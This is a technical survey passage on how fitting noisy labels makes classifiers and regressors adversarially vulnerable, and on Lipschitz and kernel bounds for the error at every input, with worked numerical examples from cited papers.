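Let $A_n$ be the set of inputs where a classifier fitted to $n$ examples disagrees with the best possible classifier. For a consistent rule, the probability of $A_n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. Belkin and colleagues show that if the rule also fits every label, $A_n$ still becomes dense, so every input eventually has an error as close to it as we like.

The proof assumes a bounded region in which the inputs have positive density and every label has some chance of being wrong. For any small distance $\varepsilon$, finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the region. With enough data, every ball very probably contains a wrongly labelled training input. The classifier fits that label and so makes an error there. Every input in the region lies in one of the balls, so it is within $2\varepsilon$ of an error.

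The two statements are compatible because the error regions shrink faster than their number grows. Suppose 10,000 training inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, 5% of their labels are wrong, and each of the 500 wrong labels causes errors across an interval of width $10^{-8}$. A new random input has a 1 in 200,000 chance of landing in one of these intervals, but the nearest one is on average only about 0.001 away. With a million training inputs, the same share of wrong labels and widths of $10^{-12}$, the chance falls to 1 in 20 million and the average distance falls to about 0.00001. A deliberate search can find such regions, but random changes to an input rarely do, which is one reason to settle for correctness at most points of a neighbourhood.

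Belkin and colleagues cite an older interpolating rule, the Hilbert kernel estimate, whose prediction does not converge as the sample grows, even at a single input chosen in advance. With probability one, it misclassifies that input infinitely often. A guarantee for that input could still hold at any one sample size, since the errors can become rarer as the sample grows.

### How much data makes a quarter of inputs vulnerable

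Density is a statement about the limit, and anyone with a finite training set needs a sample size. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, identified fitted label noise as a cause of adversarial vulnerability and gave the first such bound. Suppose that $K$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the inputs, that each ball contains at least a share $c_2/K$, and that all inputs within a ball have the same true class. Labels flip independently with probability $\eta$. If

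$$n\ \ge\ \frac{K}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{K}{\delta},$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all $n$ labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ at radius $\rho$. The reason is that each ball very probably receives a wrong label, and no two points in a ball are more than $\rho$ apart.

These assumptions are strong because they require the data to gather in a modest number of dense balls, each containing one class. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) doubt that real data look like this. They measured distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that images of different classes are not much further apart than images of the same class.

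Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Let $C$ be any closed and bounded region, $\mu(C)$ the share of inputs that fall in it, and $N$ its covering number with balls of radius $\rho/2$. If

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$ at radius $\rho$. It makes no difference what kind of classifier it is or how anyone trained it.

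For example, let $C$ be the unit square and let an attacker change each coordinate by up to $\rho=0.1$. Balls of radius 0.05 are then squares with sides of 0.1, so $N=100$. With 10% label noise, $\delta=0.05$ and all inputs inside the square, the formula gives $8{,}000\times\log 4{,}000$, or about 66,000 examples. With at least that many examples, at least a quarter of inputs have a misclassified point within the attacker's reach.

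The proof needs only one of the two classes. At least one class accounts for half or more of the inputs in $C$; call it class 0. Of 66,000 training examples, at least a quarter, about 16,600, will almost certainly belong to it. (The expected number is at least twice that, which leaves a wide margin for bad luck.)

We cover the region with the 100 balls and discard every ball that contains less than $1/(2N)$, or 0.5%, of class 0. We discard at most 100 balls, so together they contain less than half of the class. The remaining balls therefore cover at least half of class 0, and none of them is too sparse to receive data. Sanyal and colleagues had to assume dense balls, and this step makes that assumption unnecessary. The balls may also contain both classes, because the argument uses only class 0.

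For each remaining ball, the probability that a training example from class 0 falls in it and has a wrong label is at least $0.005\times0.1=0.0005$. The chance that none of the 16,600 examples does so is at most $e^{-8.3}$, or about 1 in 4,000. There are at most 100 balls, so the chance that at least one of them contains no wrong label is at most 2.5%. The remaining 2.5% of $\delta$ covers the chance of too few examples from class 0.

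So every remaining ball contains a training input of class 0 that the classifier assigns to class 1. Any other input of class 0 in that ball is within $\rho$ of this training input and is therefore vulnerable. The vulnerable inputs make up at least half of class 0, and class 0 makes up at least half of $C$, so at least a quarter of $C$ is vulnerable.

Choosing $C$ well can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose 20% of inputs are near-copies of one another that fit in one ball of radius $\rho/2$. Taking that ball as $C$ gives $N=1$ and $\mu(C)=0.2$. With the same noise and confidence, about 1,500 examples are then enough in any number of dimensions. The guaranteed adversarial risk is correspondingly smaller, at 5%.

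### Why the bound is out of reach for images

For data without such a cluster, the covering number makes the theorem almost useless in high dimensions. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. For an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires roughly $10^{784}$ samples. Counting the cubes exactly gives $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$, which is also unattainable. Yet networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images show the effect.

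Without further assumptions, no theorem can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier gives the true class everywhere except at the training inputs, where it gives the recorded labels, so it fits all the noise. Only inputs near a wrong label or near the boundary between the classes are vulnerable.

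In high dimensions, only a tiny fraction of points lie near the boundary or near a wrong label. Almost all of the sphere's surface has a first coordinate close to 0, well away from the boundary. Two random points lie about $\sqrt2$ apart, so a ball of radius below 1/4 around a wrong label contains almost none of the sphere's surface. Paleka and Sanyal prove that the adversarial risk goes to zero as $d$ grows, even with $1.01^d$ training examples. At $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples, and their bound on the risk is below $10^{-16}$.

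Real images have a lower effective dimension than a cube or a sphere, but this does not fully explain the adversarial error measured in practice. Paleka and Sanyal tested the idea against results for DenseNet121, another image network, on CIFAR-10. Adversarial error reached 80% both at a noise rate of $\eta=0.7$ with a radius of $\rho=0.001$ and at $\eta=0.1$ with $\rho=0.004$. If the images lay in $k$ dimensions, the covering number would grow as $\rho^{-k}$, and a fixed training set would give equal risk when $\eta\rho^k$ is equal. The fourfold increase in radius would offset the sevenfold cut in noise only if $4^k=7$, which makes $k$ about 1.4. That is implausibly low for photographs of animals and vehicles, so something about the networks themselves must enlarge the effect.

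### What happens in trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues began with an artificial problem. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a network with four fully connected layers and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in a direction that raises the loss. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

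The outcome depended on how much the copies differed. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the copies were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.5, it fitted every label, and adversarial error rose even more than test error. At 0.3, adversarial error climbed rapidly as soon as the network began to fit wrong labels, while test error remained very low.

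They then randomised a share of the labels in the full MNIST data, using a convolutional network, and in CIFAR-10, using ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply as label noise increased, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. In the DenseNet121 results above, at 10% noise, a change of 0.004 per pixel, about one brightness level out of 256, was enough for 80% adversarial error. The adversarial error figures are lower bounds on adversarial risk, because a search can fail to find an error that is nearby.

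In the artificial problem, Sanyal and colleagues also found that most successful attacks ended up close to wrongly labelled training examples of the opposite class in the network's internal representation. After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. After 160 steps, it had fitted the wrong labels too and had far more adversarial examples, which supports stopping training early.

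Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its inputs, also leaves some wrong labels unfitted. With random labels on 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted all of its training data, while an adversarially trained one missed 997 examples, 994 of which had wrong labels. The adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels, because randomising 15% of even 50,000 labels makes about 6,750 of them wrong.

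Adversarial training also lowers test accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues report that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% and then 81.62% as the training attacks became stronger. Part of the loss occurs because the network fails to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of cat, as well as mislabelled ones. Trimmed fits in robust statistics have the same weakness.

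Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough for robustness, and they suspect that the features networks learn are partly responsible. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that learned features can make a network vulnerable. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others.

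### The shape of the error region

The classifier on the sphere is wrong only at isolated points, and no ordinary training method would produce it. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Paleka and Sanyal use a small example to show how much this bias can matter.

Suppose all inputs lie on a line of length 100 in the plane, ten of them have wrong labels, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.1 in any direction. A classifier that is wrong only at those ten points makes at most 2% of the line vulnerable. A second classifier could instead have a T-shaped error region at each mislabelled point, with the stem touching the line at that point and the head, 2 units wide, running less than 0.1 above the line. This classifier is still right everywhere else on the line, so its average error is the same. But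 every input under a head is vulnerable to a small upward push, and the ten heads can cover 20% of the line.

Something like this happens in trained networks, at least small ones. Paleka and Sanyal generated 50 points with three coordinates, the third almost constant, and flipped 10% of the labels. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units fitted all the labels. In each of three runs, moving a point by 0.04 along the third coordinate could change the predicted class almost anywhere, but balls of radius 0.04 around the wrong labels covered only a small part of the area. The experiment is too small to establish what happens with images, but it suggests why counting balls around wrong labels underestimates the damage.

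Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed for a constant adversarial risk grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons. A proof would close much of the gap between $10^{548}$ and 50,000.

### Random, human and malicious errors

The results so far concern labels that flip at random. Human labelling errors are less evenly spread and seem to do less harm. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image got the label chosen by the majority of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit every one of these labels, and trained others on the original labels and on labels with random errors at the same rates. Random errors led to higher adversarial error than human errors on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the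 network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

Their explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours that a wrong label could put at risk. The mislabelled images did have higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model predicts an image's recorded label when it has not trained on that image.

Suppose half of all inputs fall in 10 common clusters and the other half in 10,000 rare ones. The clusters are small and too far apart for an attacker to move an input from one to another. Of 2,000 training examples, 100 have wrong labels. If the errors are random, about 50 land in the common clusters, or about five in each. If one wrong label can endanger a whole cluster, nearly half of all inputs are vulnerable. If all 100 errors fall in the rare clusters, they endanger at most 100 of the 10,000,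 which contain 0.5% of inputs. Paleka and Sanyal prove a general version of this comparison. For the second case, their result shows only that some robust interpolating classifier exists, so a real network could still do worse.

At the other extreme, an attacker may choose which examples to mislabel. Paleka and Sanyal prove a limit on how much worse these chosen errors can be than random ones. If an attacker with $n$ training examples can cause an adversarial risk $R$ at radius $\rho$, random flips at the same noise rate cause a risk of at least $R/2$ at radius $2\rho$, given a sample larger by a factor of order $\log n$. The formal result counts only inputs near a wrong label and ignores those near the class boundary. The proof again keeps only the balls that contain enough data, and uses a sample large enough that a random error is likely to fall in each.

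They describe random noise as "almost as harmful", which is true of the growth rates but overstates the harm in actual numbers. With $n=10{,}000$, 10% noise, $R=0.5$ and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 400,000 randomly labelled examples, forty times $n$. Doubling the radius is also a substantial allowance, since it multiplies the volume of a ball by about 1,000 in ten dimensions.

### Numerical labels and the curse of sample size

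In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) calculate how much fitting noisy numerical labels increases the error of even the best interpolating model. They consider models that come within $t$ of every training label and measure the worst squared error within distance $r$ of an input, averaged over inputs. If a training label contains an error $z_i$ larger than $t$ in size, the model's prediction must still be within $t$ of that label, so an attacker who can reach that training input finds an error of roughly $|z_i|-t$. The extra error from interpolation is the average, over inputs, of the largest $(|z_i|-t)^2$ among such training points within distance $r$.

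When the inputs have a density bounded above and below, the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and $t$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, this added error is of order $nr^d$ as long as $nr^d$ is small. Suppose 10,000 inputs are spread over the unit square and an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.001. On average 0.04 training inputs are within reach, so the added error for a model that fits every label exactly is about $0.04\sigma^2$. A target with a Lipschitz constant near 1 would by itself add only about $10^{-6}$. If the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.005, one training input is within reach on average, and the added error is comparable to $\sigma^2$.

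More data then make matters worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With many training inputs in range, the attacker can pick the one with the largest label error, and the resulting loss grows as $\log(nr^d)$. Eventually a model that always predicts zero is more robust, because the target is bounded. Unless $r$ is extremely small, a model can avoid this loss only if it is allowed to miss labels by about $\sqrt{\log n}$, the size of the largest label errors, so in effect it has to stop fitting the noise.

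Peng and Yang illustrate this with 80 noisy samples of the curve $x^3-x$ between $-2$ and 2. The table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions, with and without an attack that moves the input by up to 0.05.

| Method | Fit to the labels | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, altered at the training inputs | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
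| Local polynomial, altered at the training inputs | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unbounded weights near the data | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The local polynomial with unbounded weights is an example of benign overfitting. Without an attack it is nearly as accurate as the smooth fit, but with one its loss is five times as high. On another curve, with an attack of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 cut the smooth method's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating polynomial's from 1.233 to 2.246. The small network shows that exact fitting can also reduce accuracy without an attack.

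They found the same pattern in a network with three hidden layers, trained on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack of size 0.1 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The median ordinary error was lowest after 30 passes and the median error under attack after 20, so stopping when the ordinary test error is lowest is already too late for the best robustness.

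## How much does an all-points guarantee say where data are sparse?

A smooth model cannot fit every label in dense, noisy data, but it usually can in sparse data, where the fit proves little. If a neighbourhood contains three observed points, the statement "the model fits every observed point in this neighbourhood" covers only three of infinitely many inputs. If the neighbourhood contains no observed points, the statement is true of every model, including one that is wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

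### What a run of correct answers proves

Suppose someone first fixes a model and then draws $k$ independent test points from the neighbourhood, with the same relative frequencies as in $D$. Let $p$ be the share of such points on which the model fails. One test point avoids the failures with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ do so with probability $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failing share that a run without failures cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

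$$p=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Test points in the neighbourhood, all correct | Failing share may still be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For large $k$, this zero-failure bound is about $3/k$. It never reaches zero, so correct answers alone cannot give an all-points guarantee. Similar bounds exist for runs with a few failures. In high dimensions, the first row of the table is the usual case. If 10,000 test points fall in the unit square, a cell with sides of 0.1 contains 100 of them on average. The six-dimensional unit cube has a million such cells, so the same number of points leaves at least 99% of them empty.

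The bound does not apply to the points used for fitting, because the model depends on them. A lookup table that stores the training labels and is wrong everywhere else is always correct on all $k$ training points, although its failing share is 100%. A milder form of the problem arises when someone tries 1,000 models on the same 59 test points and keeps one that passes. The chance that some model with failing share $p$ passes is at most $1{,}000(1-p)^{59}$, so the bound rises from 5% to about 15%.

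Label noise also affects the test, because $p$ then measures how often the model disagrees with the recorded labels, some of which are wrong. If 5% of labels are flipped, even a perfect model passes all 59 tests only about 5% of the time.

### From the data points to the gaps between them

Without further assumptions, a finite data set does not constrain the target between the points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for robots that follow a fixed plan in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. Suppose a target agrees with the data, and a small ball contains no data point. Adding a smooth bump of height $a$ inside the ball gives one new target, and subtracting the bump gives another. Both agree with the data, but they differ by $2a$ at the top of the bump, so an interval that is valid for both must be at least $2a$ wide there. Since $a$ can be any number, a method that has to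 be right for every such target must either decline to answer or return an infinitely wide interval.

The usual remedy is a Lipschitz assumption. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that without one, guarantees from finitely many samples allow some violations.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use such an assumption to find a trusted domain, a region where a robot can rely on a learned model of its own motion. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the error $f-h$. For any input $x$ and any training input $x_i$, the triangle inequality gives

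$$\lVert f(x)-h(x)\rVert\le\lVert f(x_i)-h(x_i)\rVert+K\lVert x-x_i\rVert .$$

Now choose the nearest training input. Its distance from $x$ is at most the fill distance $b$ of the region, and its error is at most the largest training error $e_{\max}$. So at every input in the region,

$$\lVert f(x)-h(x)\rVert\le e_{\max}+Kb .$$

In their one-dimensional example, a straight line approximates a curve between $-1$ and 2. The largest training error is 0.1161, the Lipschitz constant of the error is 0.1919 and the fill distance is 0.3633. The bound is the largest training error plus the product of the other two numbers, which is $0.116+0.070$, or about 0.186.

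$K$ can be small even for a steep target if the model has nearly the same slope, because $K$ describes the error. If the model is flat where the target rises, $K$ is as large as the target's constant.

Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a two-dimensional system with 9,000 training points, the bound was 0.215, and over 70 trials the system never deviated from its planned path by more than 0.199. Plans that were not restricted to the trusted domain had an average error of 8.7. For a quadrotor with 9 million training points, the bound was 0.134 but the worst deviation was only about 0.01, so a valid bound can be very loose.

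### Where noise, outliers and gaps enter the bound

Suppose the chemist's curve is within 2 seconds of the recorded time for each of her fifty runs, and she assumes that its error changes by at most 0.5 seconds per degree. Outside the gap between 60 and 80 °C, she has a run within 1 degree of every temperature, so the bound there is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 seconds. At 70 °C the nearest run is 10 degrees away, so the bound is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 seconds.

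Label noise affects the first term of the bound. Knuth and colleagues assume exact labels, but the chemist's recorded times can be off by a second. The curve's true error at a run can therefore be a second more than the residual, which adds a second to the bound everywhere. Drawing the curve through every recorded time would make the residuals zero, but the extra second would remain, and the wiggles needed to fit the noise would increase $K$. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit that could be added to the bound.

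An outlier affects both terms. If the flask that took an hour stays in the data and the curve passes far below it, $e_{\max}$ is close to 3,600 seconds. The outlier also distorts any estimate of $K$ based on the slopes between pairs of runs, since a single pair can make the estimate arbitrarily large, as *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out. With a normal run half a degree away, the estimate would be roughly 7,000 seconds per degree.

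Knuth and colleagues drop training points whose error is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean, and keep only the region around the remaining points. This filter can fail when data are scarce. If nine errors are 0 and the tenth is 10, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is exactly 10. The filter therefore keeps the tenth point, and would do so however large its error was. When the filter does remove an outlier, the guarantee may no longer cover the area around it, which is a loss if the point was genuine.

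Sparse data affect the guarantee through the fill distance. Halving it takes about $2^d$ times as many points in $d$ dimensions, and only points that fall in the gaps help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues show the effect with a simulated vehicle whose observations all came from one corridor. A standard method set a single error bound from all the observations. For plans that left the corridor, the resulting range contained the vehicle's true path in 42% of cases with 25 observations, but in only 4.5% with 400. The extra observations narrowed the range but added no information about the area outside the corridor.

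Their own method, which uses a Lipschitz constant, certified none of the plans that left the corridor. Among safe plans inside the corridor, the share certified rose from 49% to 98% as observations increased from 25 to 400. With 400 observations, the method certified 70% of the safe plans produced by a learned policy, and 97% when the 400 observations lay where the plans went.

Anyone who can choose where to measure should therefore measure in the gaps between existing points. In *Bayesian Optimization by Kernel Regression and Density-based Exploration*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) place each new point where the existing points are sparsest. This gave much smaller fill distances than random sampling in two and five dimensions.

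### Using every data point at once

The trusted-domain bound relies on the nearest data point, but every point limits the target. If the target has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no label is off by more than $m$, then

$$\max_i\big(y_i-m-L\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)\le f(x)\le\min_i\big(y_i+m+L\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big).$$

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, study the prediction halfway between these two limits. They prove that its largest error over a bounded region goes to zero if the data fill the region, $L$ is at least the true constant, and label errors near both ends of their range keep occurring.

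When the noise is at most $m$ in size, extreme labels narrow the limits on the true value. For labels at almost the same input, the gap between the limits is $2m$ minus the range of the labels. With uniform noise between $-1$ and 1, the gap averages 0.36 for 10 labels and 0.04 for 100. But one outlier can push a limit past the true value and make the guarantee false. If the upper limit falls below the lower one, the analyst knows that an assumption was wrong.

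### Error bounds for kernel regression

Kernel regression instead measures smoothness with a norm defined by its kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. This norm, called the RKHS norm (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space), is larger for functions that are bigger or rougher, and the bounds assume that the target's norm is at most a known number $B$. The prediction at $x$ is a weighted sum of the labels, $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$, with weights that depend on the similarity scores. Gaussian process regression gives the same prediction together with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is large far from the data.

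Write each label as $y_i=f(x_i)+z_i$, where $z_i$ is noise. The error then splits in two:

$$f(x)-\sum_i w_i(x)y_i=\Big[f(x)-\sum_i w_i(x)f(x_i)\Big]-\sum_i w_i(x)z_i .$$

The bracket is the error that would remain with perfect labels, and the last sum is the effect of noise. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two parts separately. With confidence $1-\delta$, the error at every input is at most

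$$B\,s(x)+\eta(x),\qquad s(x)^2=\sigma(x)^2-\rho^2\sum_i w_i(x)^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ sets how strongly the method smooths the data and $\eta(x)$ allows for noise.

Suppose there is a single data point, $B=5$ and $\rho=0.1$, and the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and fades to 0 with distance. At the data point, the label's weight is 0.99 and $B\,s(x)$ is 0.05, so almost all the uncertainty comes from noise. Far from that point, the weight is zero, noise has no effect on the prediction, and $B\,s(x)$ is 5. The guarantee adds nothing there, because the assumption on the norm already implies that the target lies between $-5$ and 5 at every input.

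Many earlier bounds are even wider in unexplored regions because they multiply $\sigma(x)$ by the sum of $B$ and an allowance for noise. If that allowance is 4, the bound far from the data is 9, which includes 4 for noise that cannot affect the prediction there.

Teutsch and colleagues first prove a bound for a fixed input. To extend it to every input, they apply it at the points of a grid, dividing the permitted failure probability among them, and use the continuity of the kernel for the inputs in between. How much this widens the bound depends on the tails of the noise. With 1,000 grid points and $\delta=0.001$, the noise term's multiplier is about 5.5 if the tails are no heavier than Gaussian. If the analyst knows only the variance, the multiplier is about 1,400, because it then grows with the square root of the number of grid points.

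In tests with bounded noise, one to three input dimensions and up to 1,000 data points, their bounds were tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's widely used 2013 bound, and the advantage grew with the dimension. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% tighter than theirs with few data, but its noise factor grows as $\sqrt n$, and it soon became looser than theirs as data were added.

Another test used chi-squared noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. A bound designed for such tails gave an uncertainty region less than a hundredth the size of that from an earlier method for heavy-tailed noise. In a control task, the new bound allowed a provably safe action at 72% of test states, while the earlier method and the bound based on variance alone allowed none at any of them.

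*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) proves two bounds for noise that never exceeds a limit $m$. The deterministic all-points bound has a noise term of $m\sum_i|w_i(x)|$, the effect of the worst possible combination of label errors. The fixed-input bound has a noise term of $m\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)\sum_i w_i(x)^2}$. If the prediction is a plain average of 100 labels, the deterministic term is $m$, the same as for one label. The fixed-input term at 95% confidence is $0.27m$, because independent errors partly cancel.

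The table gives averages over 10,000 test inputs. A deep kernel first passes the inputs through a trained neural network.

| Problem | Actual error | Deterministic all-points bound | Fixed-input bound, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 2 dimensions, standard kernel | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Linear system, 2 dimensions, deep kernel | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Car, 5 dimensions, standard kernel | 0.51 | 10.33 | 5.60 |
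| Car, 5 dimensions, deep kernel | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 |

The all-points bounds are 9 to 25 times the actual error. The deep-kernel figures also assume that the same $B$ holds for the learned kernel. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

Reed and colleagues extend the fixed-input result to a region by taking the largest bound in it, and call the result uniform. This widens the interval at most inputs, but the 95% guarantee still applies to each input separately. Teutsch and colleagues also point out that the result does not hold uniformly.

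### Confidence in a single prediction

A classifier's user may want to know how far to trust a single prediction. In *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees*, Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner (2021) look for a score that never exceeds the true probability that the predicted label is correct, yet is high for most inputs. They assume that the probability of label 1 changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between inputs.

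Their method divides the unit cube into cells with sides of length $r$. In each cell it takes the share of examples with the predicted label and subtracts two allowances. One is for chance and depends on the number of examples in the cell. The other is $\lambda r\sqrt d$, the most the label probability can vary between opposite corners. (The published formula has $\sqrt2$ in place of $\sqrt d$, which is too small above two dimensions.)

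Suppose there are 10,000 examples in the unit square, with $r=0.1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and 95% confidence. In a cell with 2,000 examples, 95% of which have label 1, the allowances are 0.16 and 0.07, so the score for label 1 is 0.72. Making the scores valid in all 100 cells at once lowers it to 0.64. A cell with no examples gets a score of zero for either label. A cell with 100 examples also gets zero, but only because the formula is cautious. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to those 100 labels, would give an allowance of 0.14.

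They also describe a case in which sparse and dense regions need very different scores. Half the inputs lie on a coarse grid with spacing 0.1, and the other half on a fine grid in one corner of the cube. The labels are noiseless and have a Lipschitz constant of 10. All the points in the corner must share a label, so one labelled example there justifies full confidence in the rest. Neighbouring points on the coarse grid can have any labels, so even with $10^d/2$ examples, no method can justify any confidence at half of the coarse grid's points.

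Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if we know only that some classifier in a given class has a low error rate, no useful score can avoid overestimating, since the few errors could fall on any particular input. If some classifier in the class makes no errors at all, a prediction is safe wherever all the classifiers in the class that fit the data agree. Suppose the true rule is a temperature threshold and the labels are 0 up to 40 °C and 1 from 45 °C. Only temperatures between 40 and 45 °C are then in doubt. If one label at 20 °C were flipped, no threshold would fit the data and the argument would no longer apply.

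### When the assumed constant is wrong

All these guarantees need a number from outside the data, whether $K$, $L$, $B$ or $\lambda$. A number that is too low can make the bound false, while one that is too high keeps it valid but may make it too wide to use. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which an invalid bound on the norm led to significant safety violations.

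Data can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant $L$ is too low, but not that it is high enough, because the target may be steeper between the sampled points. If label errors are at most $m$, $L$ is too low whenever two labels differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs plus $2m$. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that incomplete sampling can give a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper one.

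Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried a constant about 32 times too small. It was consistent with the observations, and in the noise-free case their method certified a plan that hit an obstacle. Even after they halved the constant again, the check detected the error in only 9 of 140 conditions.

To estimate $K$, Knuth and colleagues draw batches of random pairs from a separate sample, record the steepest slope in each batch and fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima. They use the fitted limit plus a margin as $K$. Their planner needs three such constants, so 97.5% confidence in each gives about 93% confidence in all three. This figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The method also fails under noise, because two different labels at the same input imply an infinite slope.

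Other estimates have similar limits. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) requires $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta$ samples, which is 60 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. This is essentially the zero-failure bound. The bound limits how often slopes exceed the estimate, but not by how much.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds how far the estimated Lipschitz constant falls below the true one, under a mild assumption about the function. With $n$ random samples in $d$ dimensions, the chance of missing the true constant by more than $s$ is at most $3\exp(-\kappa n s^{2d-1})$, where $\kappa$ depends on $d$. Halving $s$ while keeping this bound the same takes twice as many samples in one dimension and about 2,000 times as many in six. Some assumption of this kind is necessary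 because the steepest part of the function could otherwise be too narrow for any sample to fall in it.

The norm bound $B$ is even harder to justify. The target passes through all the exact labels, so the smoothest function that does so has a norm no larger than the target's. Estimating $B$ from the fitted function's norm therefore tends to give too low a value, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it is unclear how to derive a numerical bound in practice, and a Lipschitz constant is a better basis for safety. A chemist may well know what rate of change in seconds per degree is plausible, but is unlikely to know what RKHS norm is.

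Statisticians have found the same obstacle for confidence bands. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, explains that an estimator can adjust to a target of unknown smoothness and still be about as accurate as possible, but that in general no band can do so and remain valid. *Anti-concentration and honest, adaptive confidence bands* (2013) notes that this is impossible even when the target has one of just two known degrees of smoothness. Bull shows that such bands do exist for self-similar functions, which are about as rough at small scales as at large ones. The roughness visible in the data then indicates how rough the target is between data points, but the data cannot fully confirm that the target is self-similar.

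*Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, a follow-up on confidence scores by Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, gives intervals for the label probability that are valid at each individual input, provided the upper limit on $\lambda$ is correct. However, the intervals are guaranteed to be short only for most inputs. The rest, typically in sparse regions, may get the interval from 0 to 1, which is always valid but not useful.

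## How many samples does accuracy at every input need?

With a valid limit on how rough the target can be, an analyst can calculate the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. For some kinds of target, a small maximum error takes only slightly more data than a small average error, but for others it takes more samples than anyone could collect.

### From a small average to a small maximum

On an interval, a Lipschitz constant for the error function lets the average error limit the maximum. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Suppose the error function $e$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and reaches a height $M$ at the input $x_0$. Then $e(x)\ge M-L\lVert x-x_0\rVert$, so the error lies on or above a cone of height $M$ whose base has radius $M/L$. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube and the base of the cone lies inside it, the average error is at least the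 cone's volume:

$$\text{mean}\ \ge\ \frac{v_d}{d+1}\cdot\frac{M^{d+1}}{L^d},$$
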